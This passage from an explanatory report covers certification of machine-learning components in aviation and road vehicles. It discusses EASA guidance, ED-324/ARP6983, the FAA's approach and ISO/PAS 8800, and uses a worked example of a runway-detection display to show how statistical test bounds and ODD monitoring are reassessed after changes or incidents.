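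They choose a statistical guarantee because they consider an absolute one infeasible in an uncertain environment. But a statistical guarantee also depends on the environment, because it holds only while the operational profile stays the same. The proposal is useful as a plan for dividing up the work, but for now the simpler test of the whole detector and monitor gives a bound that engineers can calculate.

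### What aviation regulators ask for

The main European text is EASA's concept paper on machine learning. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, which would include the runway display. The paper is non-binding guidance, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects.

The concept paper calls for statistical evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, applicants must choose performance metrics and check them on independent data that reflect operating conditions. Another objective, LM-04, calls for quantifiable bounds on how well the network generalises to new inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to meet it by combining extensive tests with theoretical analysis. Since bounds calculated from training data are usually too loose to be useful, most of the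 evidence will have to come from the tests. EASA (2024) published the results of MLEAP, a two-year research project to find practical methods in this area.

The concept paper also expects a system to monitor during operation whether its inputs are inside the ODD. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, calls checking that inputs fit the intended distribution "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on new data. But developers get little help with defining the ODD, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out.

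Formal methods are optional for meeting EASA's objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them among the techniques that EASA is exploring for this purpose, along with run-time monitors and automatic test generation. None of the objectives they describe requires structural coverage of the network.

EASA also restricts what developers may use a network for. Each aircraft component has a design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. At first, EASA will accept only applications whose machine-learning components contain nothing at level A or B, and only networks trained in advance on labelled data. A developer cannot claim a lower level just because the network is one part of a larger system. Adding a monitor and fallback to a detector that steers the aircraft would therefore not by itself bring it within the rules. The display in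 the worked case has a better chance of being accepted because the pilot flies the aircraft.

The next stage is formal regulation. In November 2025, EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the European Union's AI Act. The relevant part of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, and to let the people in charge monitor their operation. That part doesn't mention structural coverage or formal verification and has no specific rule on ODD monitoring, so any such requirement would have to come from EASA's specifications.

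Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026 EASA was still working on that step, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA's (2026) summary of its AI work, prepared for a conference that month, lists neither a second proposal nor a final decision on the first. In June EASA released a draft of Issue 3 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. Consultation on the draft closed on 12 August.

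### The industry standard and the American approach

An international committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for machine learning in aviation. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The earlier target was June 2026. Supporting material, including worked examples, is due in June 2027.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the SAE International and EUROCAE committee to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the committee's draft. The first edition covers only networks that developers train in advance on labelled data and that do not change in operation. Developers cannot use it if their hazard assessment calls for an assurance level above C. The committee calls its approach performance-based and equates safety in machine learning with meeting set performance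 thresholds, which makes statistical evidence central. The presentation lists no requirement for structural coverage, ODD monitoring or formal methods, but the objectives were still changing, and the first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments.

Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers must check that the trained network keeps its performance when they move it to the aircraft's hardware, and that they can do this only after integrating the parts. Testing each item separately is therefore not enough to support the implementation subclaim.

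The FAA worries that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of the finished network. It wants applicants to set requirements for the network's properties, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. In the worked case, a well-documented training process would then not make up for a missing performance test.

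The FAA has agreed on a method for one application, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins submitted descriptions of the network, its ODD, and its training data and process, along with test results showing that the network met its requirements. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The agreement is a useful precedent for the runway display but offers little guidance on anything more critical.

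### Road vehicles

For cars, the closest equivalent is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, as when a working detector fails to recognise a pedestrian.

ISO/PAS 8800 asks manufacturers for an assurance argument about the AI components in a vehicle, supported by evidence on data, testing and safety analysis. It also asks for measures to keep the system safe in operation. It leaves the choice of methods largely to the manufacturer. Statistical tests and ODD monitors are natural ways to support the argument, while structural coverage and formal proofs are options. A manufacturer that chose structural coverage would still have to explain what the coverage score shows about safety.

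### What to repeat after a change

An assurance case applies to one version of a system in one set of conditions. If the computer on the aircraft changes, earlier approval does not automatically carry over. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects an impact analysis to determine which objectives the developers must reassess. For the runway display, the developers could replay the 3,000 recorded approaches on the new computer and measure the delay between an error and the alarm. The evidence about data would remain valid.

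After retraining the network, the developers have to rebuild any monitor that reads activations, set its threshold again and remeasure coverage if they use it. They must then repeat the performance test on 3,000 approaches that did not guide the retraining.

A change in the ODD may need less work if the network stays the same. Suppose the airline wants to use the display at dusk as well, and dusk will account for 20 per cent of landings. By the stratified bound, the 3,000 daytime approaches are already more than enough for the other 80 per cent, so the developers need only 600 clean approaches at dusk:

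3 × 0.2/600 = 0.001

They must also change the monitor's light limits, test them, and repeat the simulator sessions at dusk, when the pilot may find it harder to land without the outline. If the detector does badly at dusk and they retrain it, the daytime results no longer count, so they need 2,400 new daytime approaches as well as the 600 at dusk.

The case can also go out of date even if nobody changes the system. New routes, repainted runways or a dirty camera can make the test approaches less representative. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage falling performance, drifting data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The airline could compare recent flights with the test data every few months and have people label a random sample of approaches. Labelling only the approaches that caused an alarm would miss the most important errors, those the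 monitor didn't detect.

After an incident, investigators should work out which subclaim failed. If the aircraft was outside the ODD and the outline stayed on the display, the monitoring subclaim was wrong. If the outline disappeared and the pilot reacted badly, the fallback needs attention. If the approach was inside the ODD and the monitor raised no alarm, the incident involved an undetected error of the kind the performance test was meant to limit.

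The claimed rate may still hold after one such error. With one misleading outline in 20,000 approaches in service, the 95 per cent bound is 4.7/20,000, or about one in 4,300, still well within the limit. This calculation is valid only if the airline would have noticed every misleading outline, but pilots who land safely may not report one.

The cause of the error can matter more than the rate. If investigators trace it to glare from a wet runway and the ODD list does not mention wet runways, the data subclaim is wrong whatever the rate is. The developers can exclude wet runways from the ODD only if the aircraft can detect them or the pilot can reliably switch the display off. Otherwise they have to add the condition to the list, record enough approaches to wet runways, and test the detector and monitor on them.
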